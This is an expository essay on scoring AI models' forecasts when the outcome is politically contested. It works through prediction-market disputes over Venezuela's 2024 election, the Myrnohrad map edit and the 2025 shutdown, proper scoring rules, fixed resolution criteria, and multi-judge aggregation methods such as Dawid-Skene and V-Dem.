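# Grading AI predictions when the outcome is politically disputed

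## What grading a prediction requires and how politics enters

Evaluators grade an AI model's predictions by asking the model for probabilities, waiting, and comparing those probabilities with what happened. Someone must first decide what happened. On most questions nobody notices this step, because everyone who checks agrees. An outcome is contested when organised political camps still disagree about what happened after the event. The model's grade then depends on whose answer the evaluator adopts as the ground truth, the answer treated as correct for scoring.

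Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 had a politically disputed outcome. People bet about $6 million on the winner on Polymarket, a platform where users trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. According to Struct, a website that republishes Polymarket's data, the contract on the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, would pay "Yes" if he won and "No" otherwise, including if the result was still unknown at the end of 2024. Polymarket named "official information from Venezuela" as its primary source, but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice."

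The two sources then disagreed. Shortly after midnight the National Electoral Council, the state body that runs Venezuelan elections, declared Maduro the winner with 51.2% of the vote against 44.2% for the opposition's Edmundo González. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observers in the country at the council's invitation, reported in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) that the council blamed a cyberattack and never published results by polling station. The opposition posted copies of the tally sheets that voting machines had printed at more than 80% of polling stations, and these showed a clear victory for González. The government called the opposition's data fake. Kronick (2024) concluded in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* that the paper trail, a receipt for each voter and a tally sheet for each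 machine, all but ruled out fabrication by the campaign.

CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency news site, reported that Polymarket at first showed Maduro as the winner. After a review, the platform paid the people who had bet on González, relying on the clause about credible reporting. Holders of a cryptocurrency token, UMA, made the decision by vote. A blog post of the time, *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, dates the final ruling to 6 August at the latest. It also reports that two other forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, resolved their questions to Maduro. Metaculus's rule cited the electoral council "or other credible sources", while Manifold's question was tied to the council's declared winner. A forecast that Maduro would win was therefore graded wrong on Polymarket and correct on the other two platforms.

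Who won the election had become a separate question from how Polymarket's contract should resolve. The post's writer did not think anyone seriously believed that Maduro had won, but would probably still have resolved the contract to Maduro because of the word "primary".

### From question to score

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test of a forecasting model as asking it open questions, waiting until they resolve, and then scoring the answers. Because the wait can last months or years, researchers often backtest instead, restricting the model to information available at some past date and asking about events that have happened since. Both methods have four steps, and politics can enter at the first and the third.

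Grading starts with the question and its resolution criteria, the written rules that define what counts as yes or no and which source decides. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for such criteria. A good question defines its key terms, gives an exact date and exact values for any numerical cut-offs, relies on a source whose content will be unambiguous, and leaves no technicality that could produce an answer contrary to the question's spirit. The Venezuelan rule meets the date requirement but not the source requirement, because Polymarket named two sources and did not write down how the question would be resolved if they conflicted.

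The model then gives its forecast as a probability. In the third step a resolver, which may be a person, a body, a vote or a program, applies the criteria and declares an answer. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, defines resolution as the process that selects "a contractually accepted outcome", and warns that a final answer in this sense is not a claim about "metaphysical truth". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, treat this step as a security problem and describe rulings as incorrect when they result from honest error or manipulation. They can call a ruling incorrect because the markets they have in mind have a well-defined outcome that an outsider could check it against. When camps disagree about the outcome itself, the outsider has no agreed outcome to check against and can only add another judgment.

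The last step is scoring the prediction. An evaluator who builds a test from old questions usually copies each resolution into the answer key as a hard label, a single answer that counts as correct. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, did this with 259 Polymarket contracts whose outcomes had been formally disputed. They asked five language models to settle each contract and compared the answers with the token holders' final ruling, which they call the ground truth. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched that ruling in 89.58% of cases, a figure that measures agreement with the voters. A model that answered "Maduro" on the Venezuelan contract would be marked wrong on such a test, but right if the answer key came from Metaculus.

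### The Brier score and the log score

Graders mostly use two formulas. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Lower is better for both scores, but the log score has no upper limit, so a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite score.

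Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q and reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. For the log score, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope is also zero only at p = q. Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. The absolute difference between p and y, for example, rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes 0.8 expects a difference of 0.32 when reporting 0.8 but only 0.2 when reporting 1.

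Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true probabilities, but a ranking can still reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that picks one winner of an evenly balanced presidential election and bases all its other political forecasts on that guess. The model fails completely half the time, but it is far more likely to rank first than a calibrated one.

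Now take three forecasts of a Maduro victory and score each under both verdicts.

| Probability for Maduro | Brier, verdict Maduro | Brier, verdict González | Log, verdict Maduro | Log, verdict González |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The forecast of 0.8 gets a score of 0.04 from an evaluator who follows the electoral council and 0.64, sixteen times as much, from one who follows the tally sheets. The ranking of the three forecasters also reverses. Only the forecaster who said 0.5, and so favored neither outcome, gets the same score from both evaluators.

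A proper rule rewards an honest probability of the event that sets y to 1, and that event is the resolver's ruling. Suppose a forecaster gave Maduro a 10% chance of getting the most votes, felt sure that the council would declare him the winner regardless, and saw a 50% chance that the resolver would follow the council if other evidence contradicted it. The chance of a "Maduro" ruling is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Reporting 0.55 gives an expected Brier score of about 0.25, while reporting 0.1, the forecaster's honest probability that Maduro got the most votes, gives a worse score of 0.45.

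Traders on Polymarket were in this position from the moment the polls closed. The blog post gives Maduro's odds as 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August, after voting had ended, and its writer attributed one of the falls to the US government's announcement that it thought González had won. Prices that week were largely forecasts of how the judge would rule. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a similar case, a market on Iran that traders priced near zero because they agreed that an American rescue operation did not meet the criteria. The ruling was that it did. A standard test of trading skill would class the losers as unskilled, although they had responded sensibly to public information about an ambiguous criterion.

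Past rulings are of limited help in predicting how the judge will rule. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, the rules of two markets allowed voters in 2025 to rely on a consensus of credible reporting, but voters did so only for New York's Democratic mayoral primary and refused to for the winner of a motor race in Detroit.

### Four sources of dispute

People can disagree about an outcome for at least four reasons, and more evidence resolves only the first kind of disagreement.

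**Missing evidence.** Venezuela's electoral council withheld the polling-station results and cancelled three audits planned for after the vote. Publishing the full results could have settled the count for anyone willing to look at them.

A prediction can be hard to grade when a key term is unclear, even if the facts are not. In January 2026, US special forces seized Maduro in a raid on Caracas. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled the raid was not an invasion, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela".

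After the 2018 election, Venezuela's National Assembly refused to accept Maduro's victory and named someone else president, so "official information from Venezuela" could have meant information from either side. A later Polymarket contract, on who leads the country at the end of 2026, uses the government recognised by the United Nations as its primary source, according to the copy on Struct. People who reject the UN's choice of government have no reason to accept a ruling based on it.

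Some predictions are hard to grade because they contain a word that carries a value judgment, such as "democratic". The Carter Center concluded that Venezuela's 2024 election "cannot be considered democratic", but it also found that the election was competitive and that voters had clear choices. Two people could accept all of its findings and still disagree about how unfair an election can be and still count as democratic. The forecasting site Mantic tries to avoid this problem in a question about the standard of Venezuela's next presidential election. The question lists criteria, including published polling-station results and free registration of candidates, and refers to observers' reports and statements from bodies such as the EU and the US State Department. Choosing the criteria and the judges still requires a value judgment.

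A single outcome can involve several of these at once, as Venezuela's did. Wen and colleagues name five types of dispute in their Polymarket data: semantic ambiguity, definitional uncertainty, weak evidence, inconsistent reporting and facts that change over time. All five concern wording or evidence. The list has no separate category for disputes over authority or values, which are the hardest to remove through clearer drafting and better records.

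Formal disputes are rare. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous (2026) counted 1,634 disputed contracts among 529,408 on Polymarket, or 0.31%, though they accounted for 8.6% of the money traded. That percentage is a poor measure of how often politics divides the judges. It could be too low because many of the contracts are short-lived bets on cryptocurrency prices, which a data feed can settle. It could also be too high because many disputes have other causes. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they observed concerned answers submitted too early, and Wen and colleagues classed only 20.4% of 558 disputed events as political. The rate is probably quite different for tests that ask models about elections, wars and protests.

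### Forecasts, claims about the past, and six ways to score them

"Maduro will win", said in June 2024, is a forecast, while "Maduro won", said that September, is a claim about the past. A forecaster cannot look up the answer, and even a good one will often be wrong, since events with a probability of 0.8 should fail to happen one time in five. Someone making a claim about the past may have all the available evidence, in which case an error suggests that they misread it or trusted a different authority from the evaluator's. Grading either statement still requires a judgment about which vote count is correct. That judgment determines whether a forecast of 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.04 or 0.64, and whether the later claim is marked true or false.

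The judges of claims about the past are often annotators, people who label examples for training or testing a model. Suppose ten annotators read "Maduro won the 2024 election" and seven mark it false. Majority rule produces the hard label "false" and discards the other three answers, while a soft label would record the seven-to-three split. The hard label is the same whether those three annotators were careless or belong to a political camp that trusts the electoral council.

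Evaluators and theorists have proposed six ways to score a model when its judges divide like this:

1. Fix the rules and the deciding source before the event, and score the model against whatever answer they produce, even if one camp rejects it.
2. Treat every judge as a fallible instrument, and use statistics to estimate the single answer most likely to be true.
3. Keep the judges' disagreement as part of the target, and score the model on how well it matches the spread of their answers.
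4. Count an answer as correct only when people who usually disagree with one another both accept it.
5. Score the model without any verdict on the outcome, for instance by checking whether its probabilities are consistent with each other.
6. Leave contested questions out of the accuracy score, and grade how the model behaves when users raise them, including whether it treats opposing sides alike.

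## The case for fixing the rules and the source in advance

Tournament organisers and the exchanges that run prediction markets try to prevent disputes. Before anyone forecasts, they publish what counts as yes and which source will decide, and they follow that text afterwards even when the result looks odd. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters who choose to take part have accepted the method that will score them. On this view, a grade shows how well a forecaster did at a task whose terms were public from the start, without settling who really won in Venezuela.

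Exchanges mostly defend the practice because it makes resolution predictable. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the venture capital firm a16z, argues in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that traders need to know how resolution will work before they bet, and that changing the rules later "violates the basic compact between platform and participant". Lawyers at the American firm Steptoe give exchanges similar advice for a more practical reason. Every contract has a losing side, and the losers can use an undefined term as grounds to complain to a regulator or sue.

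Fixing the rules in advance is also fairer to forecasters, whether they are people or models. Metaculus describes two forecasters who read a question carefully and interpret it in different but reasonable ways. One will get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts will be uninformative because they were forecasting different things. Sticking closely to the written text leaves fewer possible interpretations.

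In politics, the most important reason to fix the rules and the source in advance is to limit bias after the event, when the judge knows what happened and whom each possible ruling would help. A judge who dislikes the winner of an election can find grounds for doubting the count, and a company that grades its own model also has a stake in the answer. Rules written beforehand give a biased judge less room to favor one side, though they do not make anyone impartial. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to leave the judge little discretion, so that there is less to dispute afterward.

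### Tetlock's tournaments and the clairvoyance test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades scoring political forecasts this way. For a book published in 2005, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes how experts rated the probability of three preset outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts barely beat a rule that gives each outcome a probability of one third. Many also claimed afterwards to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Tetlock could correct them because he had a written record of the categories and the probabilities they gave.

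Bad memory is only one way to escape a failed prediction. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. Forecasters whose predictions fail also say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A numerical threshold and a deadline address these two excuses, respectively.

The largest test of the method began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, asked five research teams more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), all the teams forecast the same events and IARPA assessed them by predetermined criteria. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won, and its best algorithms outperformed the other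 teams by 40%. That margin would mean little if each team had been free to decide afterwards what had happened.

People who disagree about how the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat died could still agree on how to grade one of the project's questions, which asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in his remains. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled that some forecasters with strong views read this as "did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best forecasters listed the various ways polonium could have got into the body, including ways that didn't involve Israel, and so gave higher probabilities. The examiners did find evidence of polonium.

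Tetlock checks a question's wording with what he calls the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Metaculus gives "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" as an example of a question that fails, because countries now seldom declare war and instead conduct "police actions" or "special military operations". A clairvoyant who foresaw the fighting would still have to ask whether it counted as war.

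Passing the test is not enough to make a question gradable. "Will the incumbent receive more votes than any other candidate?" passes because a clairvoyant could see every ballot, but evaluators have to rely on someone's report. They therefore have to choose whom to believe as well as define the terms, and when the outcome is contested, choosing whom to believe is usually harder.

Making questions more precise can also make them less relevant to policymakers, which Tetlock calls the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Rigorous questions leave no room for debate about the answer, but policymakers care about questions such as what Vladimir Putin intends or whether the eurozone is stable, and Tetlock says that nobody can enter those in a tournament as they stand. Some critics compare forecasting tournaments to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better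 there.

He proposes breaking the large question into several small ones. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, someone might ask about attempts to block US naval forces, clashes around disputed islands and the size of the defence budget. Each answer should shift the larger debate a little, by an amount that depends on how strongly each side expected it. Suppose people who think China is becoming more aggressive put the chance of an island clash within a year at 0.4, and people who disagree put it at 0.2. A clash would double the odds that China is becoming more aggressive, while a year without one would multiply them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Three independent "yes" answers that each double the odds would turn even odds into 8 to 1.

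Much there depends on the word "independent". Margaret Levi, a political scientist in Tetlock's audience, objected that each event might be a response to some particular circumstance, and that any number of them need not add up to a more aggressive country. Tetlock agreed that they need not, and claimed only that the answers tip the debate one way or the other. In his most ambitious version, two rival camps each write ten or twenty questions that they expect to answer better than their opponents. A camp wins by doing better on both sets. At least then neither camp could complain that its opponents had picked the test.

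For some subjects, even a good cluster of questions resolves too late to test a model. *Improving judgments of existential risk* notes that the most policy-relevant questions may take decades to resolve rigorously. A model's score on rigorous political questions is therefore evidence about the part of politics that someone was able to define in writing and that resolved in time for the test.

### What naming a source does to the question

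Adding "according to S" to a question changes "Did X happen?" into "Will S report that X happened?" Metaculus recognises that question writers do this for two purposes. Sometimes they want to forecast the source's statement itself, as with electoral votes "according to the Electoral College". At other times they want to forecast the truth and accept the source as a good enough approximation, as with US deaths from COVID-19 according to the CDC, the national public health agency. Metaculus acknowledges that in many cases nobody can tell which the writer meant.

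A little algebra shows how far apart the two questions can be. Let q be a forecaster's probability that X is true, s the chance that the source reports X if it is true, and f the chance that the source reports X if it is false. Then

P(source reports X) = qs + (1 − q)f.

This equals q for every q only if s = 1 and f = 0, meaning the source is perfect. If s = f, the source's report carries no information about X, and the question tests only knowledge of the source.

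Suppose a forecaster gives the incumbent a 30% chance of getting the most votes in a presidential election. Three authors ask who won, and each names a different authority to decide the answer. The values of s and f below are invented.

| Question | s | f | Honest forecast | What it no longer measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the electoral commission declare the incumbent the winner? | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | Whether the commission counted honestly |
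| Will three named news agencies all report that the incumbent got the most votes? | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 | Who is legally the winner |
| Will the United Nations recognise the incumbent's government six months later? | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.78 | How people voted |

The forecaster's view of the voters is the same in every row, yet the honest answers range from 0.34 to 0.86. Asking about the commission mainly tests what a forecaster knows about who appointed its members and whether they would dare to announce the incumbent's defeat. If the commission declares the incumbent the winner, the answer is the same whether the opposition won narrowly or by a landslide. Asking about the news agencies tests whether a forecaster can predict if convincing evidence will reach cautious editors by the deadline. If one agency declines to name a winner, the answer is no, even if the incumbent got the most votes. Recognition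 by the United Nations depends heavily on who controls the country, so an incumbent who steals the election and keeps the army's support counts the same as one who wins it.

All three are legitimate questions, and opposing camps could agree on the answer to each, which is a real strength of the method. People who think a commission is corrupt do not usually deny that it made an announcement. But whoever writes the question has to choose an authority, and that choice determines which camp's account of the election goes into the answer key.

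The score becomes misleading when an evaluator reports it as a measure of whether a model knew who won. Suppose the commission declares for the incumbent. A model that answered 0.86 gets a Brier score of 0.02, and one that answered 0.3 gets 0.49, though both may have held the same belief about how people voted. If the second model saw only the title "Who will win the election?", it answered the question it was asked and lost marks for not guessing that the commission's declaration would settle it. Anyone who builds a test from old forecasting questions should therefore give the model the full criteria, including the source. Metaculus also asks question writers to make the title match those criteria.

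### The Myrnohrad map

In November 2025 Polymarket users were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a city in eastern Ukraine. The rule, which Struct reproduces, was specific. The contract would pay "Yes" if a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, showed any part of one named street intersection shaded red by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 15 November. The rule named two backup sources in case the map became unavailable, and any later loss of control would not count.

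The map briefly showed the intersection in red, although Russia had not taken it. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute said that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, and that it had removed the edit before work began the next day. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that Polymarket had by then paid the people who bet on "Yes", some of whom stood to make as much as 33,000%. Users had bet $1.3 million on the fate of the city. Those who lost called it a fraud, and the Institute also complained, because it had never agreed to let anyone use its maps to settle bets.

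Even the timing is unclear. 404 Media, which broke the story in *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, reported that the false advance appeared on the map just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. That was early morning in Washington, well before the night the Institute named. This matters because an edit made after midnight would have missed the deadline.

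A defender of fixed rules can fairly say that Polymarket should have followed its own text more closely. Its rule also said, "Any temporary glitches or errors in the map will not be considered." A false advance that the publisher removed within hours looks very much like such an error. On that reading, the wording favoured "No", the mistake was paying before anyone had checked, and the case does not prove that following a source literally leads to absurdity.

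Defenders of fixed rules cannot explain away the incentive to tamper with the source. Because the rule named one map and one intersection, a potential cheat knew exactly which small area to change. A vaguer rule would have been harder to corrupt. The Institute has since begun to mark its map as provisional while staff are editing and as final when they finish, so future rules could name the final map for a given day. That would help against a stray edit, but not against ordinary disagreement between mapmakers. In October, for example, the Institute's map showed a railway in the city of Kupiansk under Russian control when two rival maps did not.

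For a forecaster who gave Russia a 1% chance of taking the intersection, the ruling changed the Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.98.

### The "invasion" of Venezuela

Polymarket's ruling that the seizure of Maduro was not an invasion caused a different kind of argument, because nobody disputed the main events. American forces bombed Venezuela on 3 January and took Maduro from his compound, killing 75 people by Quartz's account, and President Trump then said that the United States would "run" the country. Traders disagreed about whether the operation was an offensive intended to establish control, as the contract required.

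Polymarket responded in a note added to the rules, reproduced by The Blaze, that Trump's remark, made while referring to talks with the Venezuelan government, did not by itself turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. The price of "Yes" fell below 5%, and the contract with a 31 January deadline eventually resolved to "No". A trader called Skinner complained that "words are redefined at will" and that the result was "plainly absurd".

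Skinner was wrong about the definition, which Polymarket was using before the raid. Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* reproduces the rule for the contract that ran to the end of 2025, and that rule contains the same phrase about establishing control. A trader who relied on the everyday meaning of "invade" had not read the terms.

Still, those terms fail the clairvoyance test. Someone who had foreseen every minute of the raid would still have to ask whose intention counted and how to establish it, particularly when the president's own words pointed towards control. The named source, "a consensus of credible sources", could report what soldiers did but had no special knowledge of what their government intended. So the platform used a note written after the event to settle much of what the rule was supposed to settle in advance. The question writer could have avoided this by asking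 whether US troops would hold a named city for 72 hours. That question would have been easier to grade but less interesting to anyone who wanted to know whether the United States was taking over Venezuela.

### The shutdown and the website

The clearest of the three cases is a Polymarket contract on which day the US government shutdown of autumn 2025 would end. The contract defined that day as the one on which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, announced that the government was no longer shut down. Under the rule as Struct reproduces it, if OPM announced the reopening a day early, the date of the announcement would count, not the date of the reopening.

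Trump signed the funding bill at about 9:30 pm on 12 November, but OPM did not update its page until the 13th. In *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama*, Squiffs and Capozzalo (2025) followed the price of "12 November" as traders worked out what the delay meant. It peaked at 97% before the signing, fell to 72% by 11 pm, and was at 1% after midnight. The market took in $30 million in four days, and people who had correctly predicted the signing date lost.

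Hall complains that they lost their bets to "a website admin's delay". Squiffs and Capozzalo have little sympathy. The rule was clear, the source was honest, and Polymarket had told traders to read the rules in a large blue banner on the page. If predictability is the aim, the ruling was correct, and a ruling for the 12th would have been unfair to the people who had read the terms and bet accordingly.

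The contract was less precise than it seemed, because it asked for a date from a source that could lag behind events by some hours. The answer therefore depended on office routine. Another Polymarket contract used the same OPM page but asked only whether the shutdown would end by 15 November. Accrue's *Will the Government shutdown end by...?* shows that it resolved to "Yes", and the delay made no difference. Question writers can avoid many odd results like this by asking for no more detail than the source can reliably record.

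### Letter and spirit

Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls questions like the one about the shutdown date "misaligned". Such a question may be perfectly unambiguous but fail to cover what the person asking cared about. Kalshi, an American exchange, had a misaligned question about the size of the television audience for the 2025 Oscars. Its rule relied on the figure that a major news source published. The New York Times published a preliminary number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Scott Alexander (2026) recounts in *Mantic Monday* that Kalshi kept to the first number, which was wrong but satisfied the rule as written.

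In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim describes two ways of writing rules, which bear on how much the spirit of a question should count. Rule writers can specify all the detail at the start, as American accounting standards do, or they can state general principles and work out the details when a case arises, which is closer to international accounting standards and most systems of law. He thinks forecasting platforms have adopted the first approach without really deciding to. One reader replied that resolving a few questions "more correctly" was not worth the uncertainty it would create about all the others.

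The reply is stronger than it may look, because political camps rarely agree on the spirit of a question. One side takes "Who won?" to mean "Who got the votes?", and the other takes it to mean "Whom did the lawful authority declare?" A judge who follows the spirit therefore has to settle the original dispute. A workable compromise is to use the question writer's intention to choose between readings when the wording is unclear, but never to override clear wording. This would not change the shutdown and Oscars rulings, and it would have helped with the raid on Caracas only if someone had recorded why the question was asked.

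Metaculus resolves questions by their written text whenever it can. Since April 2023 it has had two labels for questions it cannot settle. It labels a question "ambiguous" when what happened is unclear, for example because reports conflict, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. It does not score either kind.

In a disputed election, a question about what the electoral commission will declare resolves normally because the declaration is public, but a question about who got more votes may be resolved as "Ambiguous" and left out of everyone's record. Whether a contested outcome affects a model's score can thus depend on a few words that the question's author chose months earlier.

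Unless the question forbids it, Metaculus administrators may also replace a source that they judge "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate" with an equivalent. This is sensible when a statistical office closes, but when half the country considers an electoral commission's totals fraudulent, calling the commission inadequate means taking a side. Question writers can prevent this by stating that the question tracks the named source regardless of what others publish.

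Metaculus can correct a resolution that turns out to be mistaken, and some election questions provide for this by accepting the first call and then deferring to the final result. People who test AI models have even more freedom to make corrections. An exchange that has paid out real money has good reason to treat its ruling as final, but a test's owner can correct the answer key and rerun the scores. Owners might reopen only the answers they dislike, but they could reduce this risk by writing down beforehand what evidence would justify a change, such as a retraction by the named source.

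### The cases nobody foresaw

Careful drafting has limits, as the people who do it know well. Alexander reports that when he asked people at Polymarket for new features, they told him they were too busy making the rules clearer. He concluded that "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand".

A dispute over the 2026 Super Bowl supports him. Traders had bet about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" in the halftime show. She appeared in the background, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. Kalshi had anticipated almost exactly this, and its rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. But nobody could be sure that she had not sung. According to Steptoe, Kalshi used a clause giving it sole discretion and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for "Yes" and 74 for "No", while Polymarket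 paid "Yes" in full. The exchanges settled differently on "perform" despite seeing the same broadcast, so they are unlikely to agree more reliably on a word like "invade".

Defenders of fixed rules usually reply that such failures are rare and that the alternative is worse. Alexander says Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets each month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, and he isn't surprised that a few go wrong. He thinks nearly all the disputed rulings he lists arose from ambiguous rules, not dishonesty. If judges could depart from the text whenever it produced a strange answer, traders would have to worry about the judge's opinion in every market, including the thousands that now resolve without trouble.

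The defence works well for exchanges, and a simple calculation shows how far it applies to grading models. Take a test of 500 questions that includes one ruling like Myrnohrad's. A model that gave the false capture a 1% chance loses 0.98 points on that question, which worsens its average Brier score by about 0.002. Competing forecasts can be closer than that. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus's own weighted forecast scored 0.107 and the plain community forecast 0.108. A bad ruling distorts rankings less than average scores, because it hurts every model that judged the event correctly. A rival that carelessly gave the false capture a 20% chance would gain only about 0.0007 on the model that gave it 1%.

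This reassurance depends on the errors favouring no side in particular, so that they tend to cancel out as a test gets longer. But if an evaluator grades fifty disputed elections by the announcements of fifty electoral commissions, and those commissions usually favour incumbents, the errors will mostly favour incumbents too. Adding more elections would then only make the test a more precise measure of how well a model predicts what commissions announce.

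## The case for estimating one truth from many judges

An evaluator who relies on a single source copies every error of that source into the answer key. The evaluator can instead ask several judges and combine their answers. People who favour this approach hold that a disputed outcome has one right answer, which each judge sees with some error, just as thermometers in the same room show slightly different temperatures. For example, one candidate in Venezuela got more votes than the other, regardless of how many people deny it. The evaluator then uses statistics to estimate from the judges' answers what most probably happened and how sure to be. This suits forecast scoring because the Brier score needs a single outcome, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide beforehand which authority to believe.

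### From majority vote to Dawid and Skene

The simplest way to combine answers is majority vote. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges and 92% with eleven. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, so adding judges makes the vote less accurate.

Majority vote gives a careless judge as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that weights judges by their reliability. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their problem as estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. The model gives each judge a confusion matrix, a table of how often that judge gives each answer for each possible true answer. For a yes-or-no question, two numbers are enough: how often the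 judge says yes when the truth is yes, and how often the judge says no when the truth is no.

If the evaluator knew these numbers, the rest would be easy. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives the rule, which is to choose the answer c with the highest value of

log P(c) + Σ log P(judge m's answer | c),

where P(c) is the probability of c before anyone votes and the sum runs over the judges. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The first says yes and the others say no. The odds of yes are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the good judge outweighs the two poor ones.

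In practice the evaluator knows neither the answers nor the error rates, so the model estimates them together. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label people's boredom and engagement in video clips, sets out the steps:

1. Guess the answer to each item from the judges' labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each judge's error rates.
3. Guess the answers again, now giving more weight to the judges with lower error rates.
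4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing much.

The guesses are usually probabilities. If the model currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, a judge who said "no" gets 0.8 of an error on that item.

This looks circular, but a case with three judges shows why it can work. Let judge i be right with probability aᵢ, whichever answer is true, and let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. If errors are independent, judges i and j agree with probability

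aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) = (1 + cᵢcⱼ)/2.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. If c is twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24, so c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Taking c₁ as 0.8 gives the first judge an accuracy of 90%, and the same method gives 80% and 70% for the other two, all without looking up the correct answers.

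But c₁ could also be −0.8. The judges would then be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and every estimated answer would flip. *BayesPath* (2026), which applies a version of the model to pathology slides, notes that, in general, votes alone determine the error rates only up to a relabelling of the answers. Users normally avoid the flipped solution by assuming that most judges do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for pathology, but on a question that divides political camps it comes close to assuming that the larger camp is right.

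### How V-Dem measures democracy

The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, uses a related model to measure democracy around the world. It is based at the University of Gothenburg and has more than 4,200 country experts, typically about five of whom rate a given country in a given year. For example, they rate how free a country is from political killings on a scale from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). The experts can't simply look up the answer, since many states hide such killings.

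*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each country has a true value, z, on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives z with random error, then converts that perception into a grade using personal thresholds. In the paper's words, "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'" Suppose both perceive a country's value as 0.8, but Mary's threshold for giving a 3 is 0.5 and Bob's is 1.0. Mary gives the country a 3 and Bob gives it a 2, although they agree about its value.

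The model estimates each expert's thresholds, τ, and typical size of error, σ. The probability that an expert gives grade k is

F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Experts with a small σ get more weight.

The model can distinguish a strict expert from one who is rating a worse country only if experts rate some of the same cases. Experts on the same country already do this, often for more than a century of its history. To compare countries, V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country, and since 2016 has also given experts vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. An expert who rates the same vignettes lower than others do has stricter thresholds. Where few ratings overlap, the model relies on the assumption that experts on the same country have similar thresholds.

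Using a model instead of simple averages can make a large difference. For political killings in the Netherlands, the simple averages of the experts' grades have margins of error so wide that those for the years of Nazi occupation overlap with those for every other period. The model's estimates for the occupation are clearly below those for every other period.

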